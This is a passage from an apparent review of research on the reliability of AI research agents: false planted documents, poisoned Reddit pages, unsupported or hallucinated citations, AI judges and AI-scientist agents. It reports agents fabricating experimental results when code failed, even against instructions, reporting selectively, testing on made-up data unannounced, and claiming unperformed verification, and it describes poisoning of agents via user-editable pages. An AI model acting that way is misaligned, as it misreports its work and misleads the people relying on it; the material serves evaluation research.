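DeerFlow endorsed the false conclusion in 67 per cent of reports on average, and WebThinker in 55 per cent. The difference was statistically significant with only one of the three models, Intern-S1-Pro, where it arose mostly because WebThinker retrieved the false documents less often. Using a more capable model did not reliably help. DeepSeek-V4 Pro had the highest general benchmark score of the three but was the most easily misled in WebThinker.

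### Able to check, but not checking

The three models that ran the agents were among the five that screened the documents. Each had therefore labeled every document false when asked to check it alone, yet the agents adopted the documents' conclusions in more than half of their reports.

Part of this contrast comes from how the team built the test. They rewrote any document that a screening model accepted and included it only once the models rejected it, so the models' perfect record doesn't measure their skill. The screening also contained no true documents, so it doesn't measure how often the same models would reject a sound source. The agents were only asked to answer a question, while the screening models were given strong hints. Their instructions told them to be sceptical, to search for the specific numbers and to remember that synthetic documents often carry forged web addresses.

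Even with these reservations, the experiment shows that a model can fail to reject a false source even when it has the means to do so. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, call this a "knowledge-action gap". They tested 17 models in three kinds of search agent on 300 questions, each with one unreliable page among the real search results. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 4.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 90.5 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, depending on the model and the agent design. False information was the most harmful type of content, ahead of hidden advertising and biased material. A warning in the agent's instructions did little to reduce unsafe answers, but using GPT-4.1-mini to screen the pages first cut their share by about half.

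When used to screen pages, however, GPT-4.1-mini caught only 44.2 per cent of the unreliable ones, even though nobody had tried to make them hard to spot. So some failures happen because the agent never checks the page, while others would happen even if it did.

An agent may also express distrust of a source and act on it anyway. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), models rated the credibility of false notices and then received a request that would lead them to act on the notice. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave low ratings to notices about logistics but still acted on 48 per cent of them, while it refused every notice that asked for passwords or payments. The experiment tested actions such as using a tool, not research reports. It also found that asking for a rating first can reduce harmful actions, so models may act on false notices more often when nobody asks for one.

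### Two defences

One remedy for agents that can check sources but don't is to tell them to. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* tested this with DeerFlow by adding an instruction to the user's question. The agent was told to treat retrieved information as unverified, to support every claim that affects the conclusion with a primary source or independent reliable ones, and to qualify or omit the rest. With this instruction, the share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion fell from 60–76 per cent to 37–57 per cent, depending on the model.

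In the second defence, another agent running on the same model checks the finished report. It picks out the claims that matter to the conclusion and searches for evidence on each. It keeps the claims it can support, corrects those the evidence contradicts, and qualifies or removes the rest. This reduced the share to 20–58 per cent.

Using both defences worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, and the lowest rate was 15 per cent. With Intern-S1-Pro, the two together did worse than either alone:

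| Defence, with Intern-S1-Pro | Reports that endorsed the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Instruction to verify | 57% |
| Claim-by-claim check afterwards | 58% |
| Both | 62% |

The researchers suggest that the second agent searched the same mixture of real and false pages, found the false documents again, and took them as confirmation. Any checker that shares its sources with the author has this weakness. But the difference is four or five reports in a hundred, so it could also be chance. The figures do show that a second check does not always add protection to the first.

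### When the right answer is there to find

Many of the false conclusions in the MisKnow-Agent experiment concern things that do not exist, such as the setting in Gaussian 23. These are unusually hard to refute because people rarely write that a program lacks a feature they have never heard of. An agent that searches for contrary evidence may find none and treat its absence as confirmation. Other experiments therefore make the correct answer available to the agent.

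*DRNOISE* (2026) contains 100 questions that an agent can answer by combining several records. One asks which supplier held a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single document names the supplier, but two separate sets of records lead to the same company. One set contains certificates and shipment logs, and the other contains payments and gate times. The researchers then add a short trade review that names a different company.

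| Model | Correct without the false summary | Correct with it | Right answers replaced by the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The last column covers only questions that the same model had answered correctly without the summary, so it was capable of answering them. In every run with the false summary, GPT-5.4 also retrieved at least one true record. But it stopped after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and found a complete set of records in 16 runs instead of 45.

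A simple model shows why stopping early is so costly. Suppose that refuting the summary takes m further searches, and that before each one there is a probability s that the agent settles for the answer it has. The chance that it gives the false answer is then

1 − (1 − s)^m.

If s is 0.2 and the refutation takes four searches, the formula gives about 59 per cent, even for an agent that always recognises the truth once it has the evidence. Allowing more searches would not help, because the agent ends the search itself. The formula describes an idealised agent, and the researchers did not estimate s for a real one.

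The strongest evidence that early stopping explains these errors comes from a test without searching. When GPT-5.4 received all the records at once, it answered every question correctly without the false summary and 91 of 100 with it. When it had to search for the records, it answered only 12 of 100 correctly with the summary. Early stopping does not explain every error, however. The researchers examined three runs closely, and in two of them the agent gave the false answer after retrieving a record that refuted it.

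Instructions also helped, but their wording mattered. A general instruction to verify raised the score from 12 to 28. Two versions that told the agent to distinguish summaries from underlying records reached 67 and 64, but whoever wrote them knew what the trap was, so these scores are less impressive than they look. Presenting the false claim as a hedged post by an anonymous forum user reduced its influence, but GPT-5.4 still adopted it on 54 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

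Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, found a similar collapse with older models. They built four small invented internets, so that no model could know the answers from training, and placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent and o3's from 48.4 to 16.7 per cent, but the models' stated confidence remained high. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98 per cent without the article and 93 per cent with it. GPT-5 averaged 6.5 searches and page visits without the article and 6.6 with it. Neither this experiment nor *DRNOISE* suggests that agents investigate much further when sources conflict.

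Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents treat a high search rank as a sign of reliability. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because they never placed the article lower in the search results. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* moved its documents and found a small effect, which suggests that whether there is a direct answer matters more than where it appears.

Agents find it harder to reject a page that answers the question falsely than one that is irrelevant. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested 12 search systems with pages that were irrelevant, false or from disreputable-looking websites. DR-Tulu, an open research agent, gave wrong answers in 34 per cent of runs when every page was irrelevant and 59 per cent when every page was relevant but false. Several smaller systems ignored obvious warning signs, such as addresses from a list of known fake-news sites. The pages in that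 part of the test were factually correct, so this did not harm the answers, but the same habit would leave these systems exposed to false pages.

A model's existing knowledge offers some protection against false sources. When every page was false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly. On harder questions about less familiar facts, which people usually use research agents for, the systems' scores fell almost to zero.

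### How often does an agent meet a false source?

The experiments measure what happens once a false page is within reach, not how often one is. In the MisKnow-Agent experiment, the share of affected reports is the product of two rates:

share of runs that retrieve a false document × share of those that adopt its conclusion.

Across the six combinations of agent and model, agents retrieved a planted document on 72 to 98 per cent of questions, because Dong and colleagues had written the documents to match the questions. WebThinker with Intern-S1-Pro retrieved one on 72 per cent of questions and adopted its conclusion in 76.4 per cent of those cases, or 55 per cent of all questions. If only one ordinary run in 20 retrieved a comparable page and two thirds of those runs adopted its conclusion, about 3 per cent of reports would be affected. Dong and colleagues caution that their results measure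 susceptibility, not how often deployed agents fail.

Estimates of how often agents meet unreliable sources depend on what researchers count. Dong and colleagues classed 380 of 8,933 top search results, or 4.3 per cent, as content farms or similarly poor sites. If these were spread evenly, an agent that read 20 results would meet at least one in more than half of its runs, though a poor site is not necessarily wrong about the point the agent is checking. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) looked instead at the sources that assistants cite, and found that 0.7 per cent of Perplexity's were not credible. GPT-4o and GPT-5 used a wider range of sites and met unreliable content more often.

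Exposure is also uneven across topics, because agents return to the same pages. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) asked five agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription or choosing antivirus software. Pages that anyone can write on, mostly Reddit threads, kept reappearing in answers to differently worded questions. They made up 12.1 per cent of the citations from Gemini's agent and 0.4 per cent of those from OpenAI's.

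The team then simulated a short false addition to one such page, without changing the live web. With the most susceptible of three open agents, the page came up in about 61 per cent of runs, and about 31 per cent of all reports mentioned the invented product or business. In a separate simulation with questions about medical supplements, the agent recommended a nonexistent substance in 10 per cent of reports. These agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the team did not test the attack on the commercial products. Excluding all such pages stopped the manipulation but made the reports worse, because those pages contain the most useful experience for many consumer questions.

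After an early version of the study appeared, several online communities reported that they had been targeted with content meant to influence AI answers, and they changed their moderation. Some pages also carry instructions that make an agent hand over private data. Even careful sources can mislead an agent, because scholarly databases now list some references to papers that do not exist.

Often, nobody has to plant misleading information for an agent to find it. SFU News' *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that researchers at Simon Fraser University asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, three conditions with links to stem cell treatment. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers.

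## How often are the claims and citations in finished reports wrong?

An agent can read an accurate page and still cite it for something the page does not contain. Researchers look for such errors in finished reports by following the citations and applying three tests, each stricter than the one before:

- The link test asks whether the cited address opens.
- The topic test asks whether the page is about the subject of the claim.
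- The support test asks whether the page backs up the claim itself.

Suppose the cargo-bike report states that the market leader sells its basic model for €4,600 and cites that firm's product page. The page opens and describes the right bike, so the citation passes the link and topic tests. But the page lists the price as €4,900, so the citation fails the support test. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a set of 130 web-research tasks, gives a misreported price from the correct product page as an example of this kind of error. Readers can easily miss it because, at a glance, the page seems to confirm the claim.

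A claim can be true even if its citation fails the support test. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, describes an answer that said an mRNA vaccine remained about 91 per cent effective against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure was roughly right and the answer named the right trial, but the reference number led to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Assistants can also have good evidence that they do not cite. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), 14 to 53 per cent of the claims made by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok relied on pages that the assistants had found but did not cite.

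### Links that do not open

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) applied the link test to about 23,000 web addresses from ten systems' answers to the DeepResearch Bench questions. Two of the systems were research agents, and the other eight were simpler models that run a single search before answering.

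A program requested each address much as a browser would. If the address returned an error or did not respond, the program looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A copy meant that the page had existed and later disappeared. If there was no copy, the team counted the address as hallucinated, meaning that it probably never existed.

| System | All dead links | Hallucinated | Once existed |
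|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI research agent | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Two Claude models with search | 7.8–8.5% | 3.0–3.2% | 4.8–5.2% |
| Two Gemini models with search | 5.4–5.9% | 4.6–4.8% | 0.8–1.1% |
| Four OpenAI models with search | 5.4–8.8% | 5.4–8.8% | 0% |

Hallucinated links therefore made up between 3 and 13 per cent of the total, depending on the system. The number per report varied more, because the agents cited different numbers of pages. Gemini's agent averaged 113 links per report, of which 13.3 per cent, or about 15, were hallucinated. OpenAI's averaged 41, of which 3.5 per cent, or about 1.4, were hallucinated. A reader who tried five random links would have roughly an even chance of hitting a hallucinated one in a Gemini report and about a one-in-six chance in an OpenAI report.

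Together, the two agents hallucinated 10.7 per cent of their links, compared with 4.8 per cent for the eight simpler models. But Google's Gemini agent supplied 11,309 of the agents' 15,430 links, so the combined figure mostly reflects that one product. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight simpler models. Google's agent does have a problem, since the same Gemini model hallucinated only 4.8 per cent of its links when it ran a simple search. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent working over many steps may blend the addresses of several pages into a plausible new one. They could not test this because they had no access to the products' internal workings.

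The rate of dead links also varies by subject. In a second experiment, three search models answered 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields and produced 168,021 links, of which 8.2 per cent were dead. The share ranged from 5.4 per cent in business to 11.4 per cent in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 4.0 per cent in mathematics and 17.4 per cent in medicine.

### Does a missing archive copy prove invention?

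The lack of a Wayback Machine copy does not prove that a particular link was hallucinated. The archive has not saved every page, so a real page that disappeared before the archive reached it would count as hallucinated. The ten systems' answers also came from an existing collection, so pages had time to disappear before the team checked them.

Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds but acknowledge that this error raises them. Other errors lower them. For example, the archive sometimes saves an error page for an address that never existed, which makes the address look real. The team also left out addresses that refused automated visitors. When it opened a sample of 383 such addresses in a real browser, almost all belonged to working sites, so leaving them out probably made little difference. The sample does not show how many real pages the archive missed, so the true rate could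 be higher or lower than the published rate.

Looking at many links together is more informative, because the archive has copies of some ordinary pages that have disappeared. It had copies of 65 per cent of the dead links from OpenAI's agent, but none of those from the four OpenAI search models. If those models had cited real pages that later went offline, the archive should have had at least a few of them, so it is more likely that the models invented the links.

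An agent can read a real page and still report an address for it that never existed. In one *Mind2Web 2* run, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator opened the correct page about a fellowship, then reported an address that differed from the real one by a few words. The link test would class this as a hallucinated link, although the agent had only miscopied the address.

Technical faults can also make real references look invented. In his first count, Jeong overstated the number of invented references more than tenfold because his program treated temporary refusals from a busy database as missing records.

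### A tool that checks links

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, an 83-line program that a model can use to check its own links. It classifies each link as live, dead but archived, probably hallucinated, or unknown. The model can then replace a bad link and check again.

The team gave the tool to three search models and asked them 435 questions. It reports that the share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The detailed results do not fully match these figures:

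| Model | Dead but archived | Probably hallucinated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 20.2% |

For GPT-5.1, the two kinds of bad link add up to 2.4 per cent, so its rate is below 1 per cent only if the probably hallucinated links are left out. The team also opened 600 unknown links from an earlier run in a real browser and found that 11 per cent were dead. At that rate, dead links among the unknown ones would add one or two percentage points to each model's total.

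The tool still removed most of the bad links, but it works only if the model acts on the results. The small model GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, in one case through 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5 per cent of its final links were dead. The experiment also did not include research agents. It did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims, and a model could pass the tool's check by citing any page that opens.

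### Working links, unsupported claims

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PwC applied all three tests to reports from 14 language models, which they ran in their own research agent. A program extracted each cited sentence from the reports and fetched the cited page. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on the topic and whether it supported the sentence. The table shows results for eight of the models.

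| Model | Link opens | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

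Across the 11 commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links opened and at least 80 per cent of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims. GPT-5.4 had the best links but a below-average support score, so working links are weak evidence that the claims are sound. Some newer models did worse than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

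These scores come from one agent built by PwC, not from the research products that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell. The number of questions is also uncertain. The paper gives it as 130, but in some cases the models produced a cited report for 83.3, 93.3 or 96.7 per cent of questions. No whole number out of 130 gives these percentages, but 25, 28 and 29 out of 30 do.

### How the scoring affects the result

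The method also treats a citation at the end of a passage as the source for the uncited sentences before it. Suppose the cargo-bike report contains three sentences, on rising demand, the leader's new factory and the leader's price, with one link to the product page at the end. The judge would test all three against that page, and two would probably fail. This is fair, since the report gives readers no other source for those sentences. But the method penalises loosely placed citations as heavily as made-up facts.

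The judge also checks each sentence against one cited page at a time. If a sentence compares two firms' prices and cites a page from each firm, both citations can fail because neither page alone supports the whole sentence, even though the two pages together do.

A claim passes if its facts are "supported or consistent", and fails if the page contradicts them, does not mention them, or leaves the judge uncertain. Counting uncertain cases as failures lowers the score, while accepting facts that are merely consistent with the page raises it.

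The judge may also have seen only part of each page. The software cut pages to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, for the topic test. Onweller and colleagues do not mention a limit for the support test. If the same cut applied, a correctly cited claim would fail the support test if its evidence came at the end of a long document, while the opening would still be enough to pass the topic test. The cut could then explain part of the gap between the two scores.

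Most of these choices make the citations look worse, so a careful reader would probably find support more often than the 39 to 77 per cent figures suggest. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the same rules applied to all of them, but those rules still put a model at a disadvantage if it cites several pages per sentence or one page per long paragraph.

### Does more searching weaken the support?

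The PwC team also varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and page visits) for two models. The table shows the share of claims that passed the support test.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 17 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 from 80 to 58 per cent, while more than 92 per cent of links still opened and led to pages on the topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. They argue that a model with many sources can still find relevant pages but has more trouble tracking which fact came from which page.

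This explanation is plausible, but the scoring could produce a similar pattern. An agent that has read more pages can write more sentences that combine several of them, and the judge's method penalises these. It may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support than general ones. The team could separate these effects by scoring each sentence against all its cited pages at once.

The size of the decline is also uncertain. A report based on two tool calls is likely to contain few citations, and the paper does not give the number of claims behind each percentage. Of the 62 points GPT-5.4 lost, it lost 33 between 2 and 10 calls, 9 between 10 and 100, and 20 between 100 and 150.

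A report with a lower percentage of supported claims can still contain more of them in total. If a short report made 10 claims and 79 per cent were supported, it would contain about 8 supported claims. If a longer report made 100 claims and 17 per cent were supported, it would contain 17, but the reader would have to identify and discard the other 83.

### Counting citations or counting statements

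The PwC score starts from citations, so it does not cover statements that have none. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE* (2025), measured both. They put 303 questions to nine public search and research products and recorded the answers as of 27 August 2025. Some questions came from experts, while others concerned debates, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. An AI judge compared every statement in an answer with every source the answer listed, which gave two measures:

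citation accuracy = citations whose page supports the statement ÷ all citations

unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ all relevant statements

| Research agent | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 53.6% |

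You.com's agent had fairly accurate citations, but three quarters of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed. It would rank well above Gemini on citation accuracy but below Gemini on the share of statements that were supported.

Some of the paper's figures for relevant and unsupported statements look unreliable. Perplexity's answers averaged 30 statements and 0.2 citations per statement, or about six citations, of which three or four should have been accurate. The judge considered about seven of the 30 statements relevant to the question, and 97.5 per cent of relevant statements were reported as unsupported. Almost all the accurate citations would therefore have to belong to irrelevant statements. For GPT-5 and a second You.com agent, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100 per cent (87.5 and 12.5 for GPT-5). Two separate measurements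 would rarely do this, so there may be a calculation error. Gemini's citation accuracy is also 50.3 per cent in the paper's table but 40.3 per cent in its text.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested AI-Q, an openly available agent from Nvidia, on 50 questions. In its reports, 87.6 per cent of citations supported their sentence, but only 64.5 per cent of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them. If a report had ten sentences that needed a citation, and it cited four correctly and left six uncited, it would score 100 per cent on the first measure and 40 per cent on the second.

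On a smaller set of 20 questions, the second measure was 58.7 per cent for AI-Q, 28.5 per cent for MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent for TrajectoryKit. These agents ranked first, second and third among open systems on DeepResearch Bench, which suggests that a high rank for report quality does not guarantee sound citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original pages, which is mostly a bookkeeping problem, while TrajectoryKit repeatedly invented precise statistics and cited real sources that did not contain them. Hirsch and colleagues classed 95 per cent of the errors in TrajectoryKit's final reports as hallucinations, compared with 11 per cent for MS-Agent.

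### Citation accuracy on harder tasks

For *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Oppo's AI Agent Team (2025) asked experts to rewrite the 100 questions of DeepResearch Bench as longer and more demanding tasks, creating a test called FINDER. On FINDER, OpenAI's o3 research agent had the highest citation accuracy, at 66.0 per cent, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent at 57.1 per cent. Perplexity's agent scored 5.3 per cent. According to Rao and colleagues, accuracy on the original questions had ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's agent to 94 per cent for Claude with search. Oppo's team attributes the lower scores to the stricter tasks.

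A report can also score reasonably well on accuracy with almost no useful citations. The open system MiroThinker scored 41.6 per cent for accuracy on FINDER but averaged about one supported citation per task.

The same team sorted failures from about 1,000 reports into 14 types, a scheme it calls DEFT. The most common type, at 19 per cent, was "strategic content fabrication", in which an agent invents material that looks professional. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes a report in which an agent claimed that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2 per cent a year for 20 years, although no such data is public. In another report, an agent listed 24 references and said it had verified them all, but several links were dead and others led to reviews instead of original research.

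The 19 per cent is a share of failures, not of claims or reports, so it would stay the same if agents made half as many errors of every type. Developers might use it to decide which problem to tackle first, but it doesn't measure how often readers will encounter fabricated content.

### Real papers, wrong claims

In biomedicine, agents can cite a paper by its number in a database such as PubMed instead of by a web address. Jeong checked 4,863 such references from agents running on three openly available models, DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.1. About 35 (0.7 per cent) did not exist. Of the 4,649 real references he could assess, 15.9 per cent did not support the claim they were cited for.

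The rate of invented references is low partly because PubMed numbers its records more or less consecutively, so a made-up number of the right length usually belongs to a real article. The link test misses these inventions, and they are counted as citations of the wrong paper instead. A made-up web address usually leads nowhere, so the 0.7 per cent figure does not show that these agents invent references less often than the agents in the study of web links.

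The support figure depends heavily on whether partial support counts as success. Jeong's main judge found that 37.4 per cent of the cited papers fully supported their claim and 46.7 per cent supported part of it, though Jeong's paper elsewhere gives the partial share as 28.1 per cent. On the main judge's figures, the agents were right 84 per cent of the time if partial support counts and 37 per cent if it doesn't. The PwC study has no middle category, so it had to classify every such case as either supported or unsupported.

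### How reliable are AI judges?

Almost all the support figures come from language models that act as judges, because people could not read tens of thousands of pairs of claims and pages. The errors of a judge do not simply cancel out. Suppose that a share s of claims really has support, that the judge accepts a supported claim with probability a, and that it accepts an unsupported one with probability b. The measured rate is then

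s × a + (1 − s) × b.

If s is 80 per cent, a is 80 per cent and b is 10 per cent, the measured rate is 66 per cent, 14 points too low. For a worse agent, with s at 40 per cent and the same judge, the measured rate would be 38 per cent, only 2 points too low. A strict judge therefore lowers the scores of good agents more than those of weak ones, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is.

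The studies checked their judges in different ways:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Mind2Web 2* | 720 yes-or-no checks against one person | 95% agreement, or 99% correct after a review of the differences |
| Hirsch and colleagues | 50 sentences, six possible labels, against people | 76% agreement |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 100 checks of support against people | Correlation of 0.62 |
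| Jeong | Two AI judges against each other | Kappa of 0.76 |
| Jeong | AI judges against non-expert people | Kappa of 0.29 and 0.51 |
| Onweller and colleagues | Manual review of 50 to 100 judgements | No agreement rate given |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Jeong's two AI judges agreed with each other much more than with people, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that both are right. His second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, rated 10.6 per cent of papers as unsupportive, compared with 15.9 per cent for the first. The human reviewers flagged fewer papers than the AI judges, but they were not medical experts, so their judgement is not conclusive.

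A model used as a judge may also favour its own output. Jeong's main judge, GLM-5.1, was also one of the models tested. It was stricter than Opus 4.7 with the other two models but more lenient with itself, rating 56.7 per cent of its own references as unsupportive, compared with 64.9 per cent when Opus judged them. GLM-5.1 had only 97 references, so this difference could be chance. In *DeepTRACE*, GPT-5 was the default judge and GPT-5's agent had the highest citation accuracy, but the study does not test whether the two are connected.

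*Mind2Web 2* has the best result, at 99 per cent, partly because its checks were easier to judge. People spent many hours preparing a separate checking program for each task, with precise questions such as whether a wardrobe fits the user's budget. The judge and the human evaluator disagreed on 35 of the 720 checks. One of the judges' developers then reviewed those 35 and attributed 27 to mistakes by the evaluator. Nobody reviewed the other 685 in the same way, so errors that the judge and the evaluator shared would have gone unnoticed.

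*Mind2Web 2* also measured how often a whole answer was right. In mid-2025, OpenAI's research agent, the best of the ten systems tested, satisfied every requirement on 28 per cent of the tasks. People did so 54 per cent of the time on a subset of 30 tasks.

### Comparing the results

| Study | Date | Systems | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind2Web 2* | June 2025 | Ten search and research systems | Tasks with every requirement met | 6–28% |
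| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | August 2025 | Five research agents, as listed above | Citations whose page supports the statement | 50–79% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | August 2025 | The same five | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 12.5–97.5% |
| Oppo's team (FINDER) | December 2025 | OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity agents | Citations whose page supports the claim | 66%, 57% and 5% |
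| Oppo's team (DEFT) | December 2025 | About 1,000 reports | Failures that were fabrications | 19% |
| Rao and colleagues | April 2026 | Two research agents and eight search models | Links that probably never existed | 3–13% |
| Onweller and colleagues | May 2026 | 11 commercial models in one agent | Cited claims that the page supports | 39–77% |
| Jeong | June 2026 | Agents on three open models | Real papers that do not support the claim | 15.9% or 10.6%, depending on the judge |
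| Hirsch and colleagues | August 2026 | AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit | Sentences needing a citation that their citations support | 59%, 29% and 7% |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because one study reports a share of links, while others report shares of citations, statements, failures or tasks. The DeepHalluBench scores also cover the agents' notes.

Even studies that measure nearly the same thing can disagree widely. Perplexity's research agent had a citation accuracy of 58 per cent in *DeepTRACE* and 5 per cent on FINDER, in papers published within four months of each other. The questions were different, and the product may have changed between the tests. Studies can also treat unreadable pages differently. *DeepTRACE* left out the roughly 15 per cent of pages it could not read, but a study that counts such pages as failures will report a lower score for the same answers.

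All the results in the table predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. Research on agents tends to lag behind the products, and even the October 2026 paper by Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The newest models may cite more accurately, but that isn't certain, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than their predecessors.

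## Do agents that run experiments report results they never obtained?

Some research agents, often called AI scientists, propose a hypothesis, write code to test it, run the experiments and write a paper about the results. A reader can check a citation by opening the cited page, but the only evidence for an experimental result is the agent's own code and logs.

Suppose the cargo-bike company asks an agent which of two methods forecasts its sales better. The program for the second method crashes, but the agent writes that it cut the average error from 14 to 9 per cent. The number is plausible, and the agent's paper describes the test in detail. Only the log, the program's record of its run, shows that the test never finished.

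In autumn 2024, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, which it said could automate the whole research process for about $15 a paper. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) assessed it independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* and found manuscripts with hallucinated numerical results and experiments that did not support the stated conclusions.

Models can also report entire runs that never happened. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a search through models' answers for statements that a machine had run a computation and returned a result. Two experts confirmed ten cases in which the claimed run was fabricated. The search looked only for certain wording, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

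### MLR-Bench

The best-known figure for fabricated experiments, 80 per cent, comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which collected 201 research tasks from workshops at three machine-learning conferences. The paper used all 201 to test how well models generate ideas and proposals, but only ten to test experiments. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran the experiments for those ten with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

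Two language models then judged the work, with access to the code and execution logs. In eight of the ten tasks, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. In the case the team describes in most detail, the agent could not get the experiment to run, so it wrote code that generated simulated results and reported those. Agents did this even when explicitly told not to fabricate results.

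The team picked the ten tasks by hand for their suitability, and ten is too few to give a precise rate. Even with ten tasks drawn at random, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 44 and 97 per cent.

The figure is also old. Some of the same researchers returned to their own system, MLR-Agent, in *FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and found fabrication in 15 of the 30 papers they examined. The agent was still using models from the first half of 2025, so neither result describes current agents.

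### Fabrication and bad method

A paper can mislead even if the agent ran every experiment in it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open systems, Agent Laboratory and Sakana's AI Scientist v2, for four methodological flaws. They invented a task that no model could have seen in training, in which a program must work out the hidden rule that determines which strings of coloured shapes are acceptable.

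| Fault | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | The system chose from 20 datasets of varying difficulty | When AI Scientist v2 could see earlier scores, 47% of its choices were from the easiest of five levels, against 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list |
| Letting test data into training | Wrong labels limited honest accuracy to about 70 or 80% | Neither system used the test data in training, but both sometimes tested on a subset or on data they had made up, without saying so |
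| Misusing metrics | Two equally valid measures gave different scores | No sign of deliberate misuse, though the choice could depend on the order in which the task listed them |
| Reporting selectively | The team reversed the test scores of five candidate experiments | Both systems favoured high test scores, even when the other results were poor |

The made-up datasets come close to fabrication, since the paper describes a test on data that the agent did not use. Selective reporting is different because every number in the paper can be real. Suppose an agent tries 20 variants of a method, each with a true accuracy of 70 per cent, on a test of 1,000 questions. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of

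√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

If the deviations are independent, the best of the 20 variants will score about 2.7 points too high on average. An agent that reports only this variant will claim an improvement that does not exist, and checking the score against the log will not reveal the error because the two will match.

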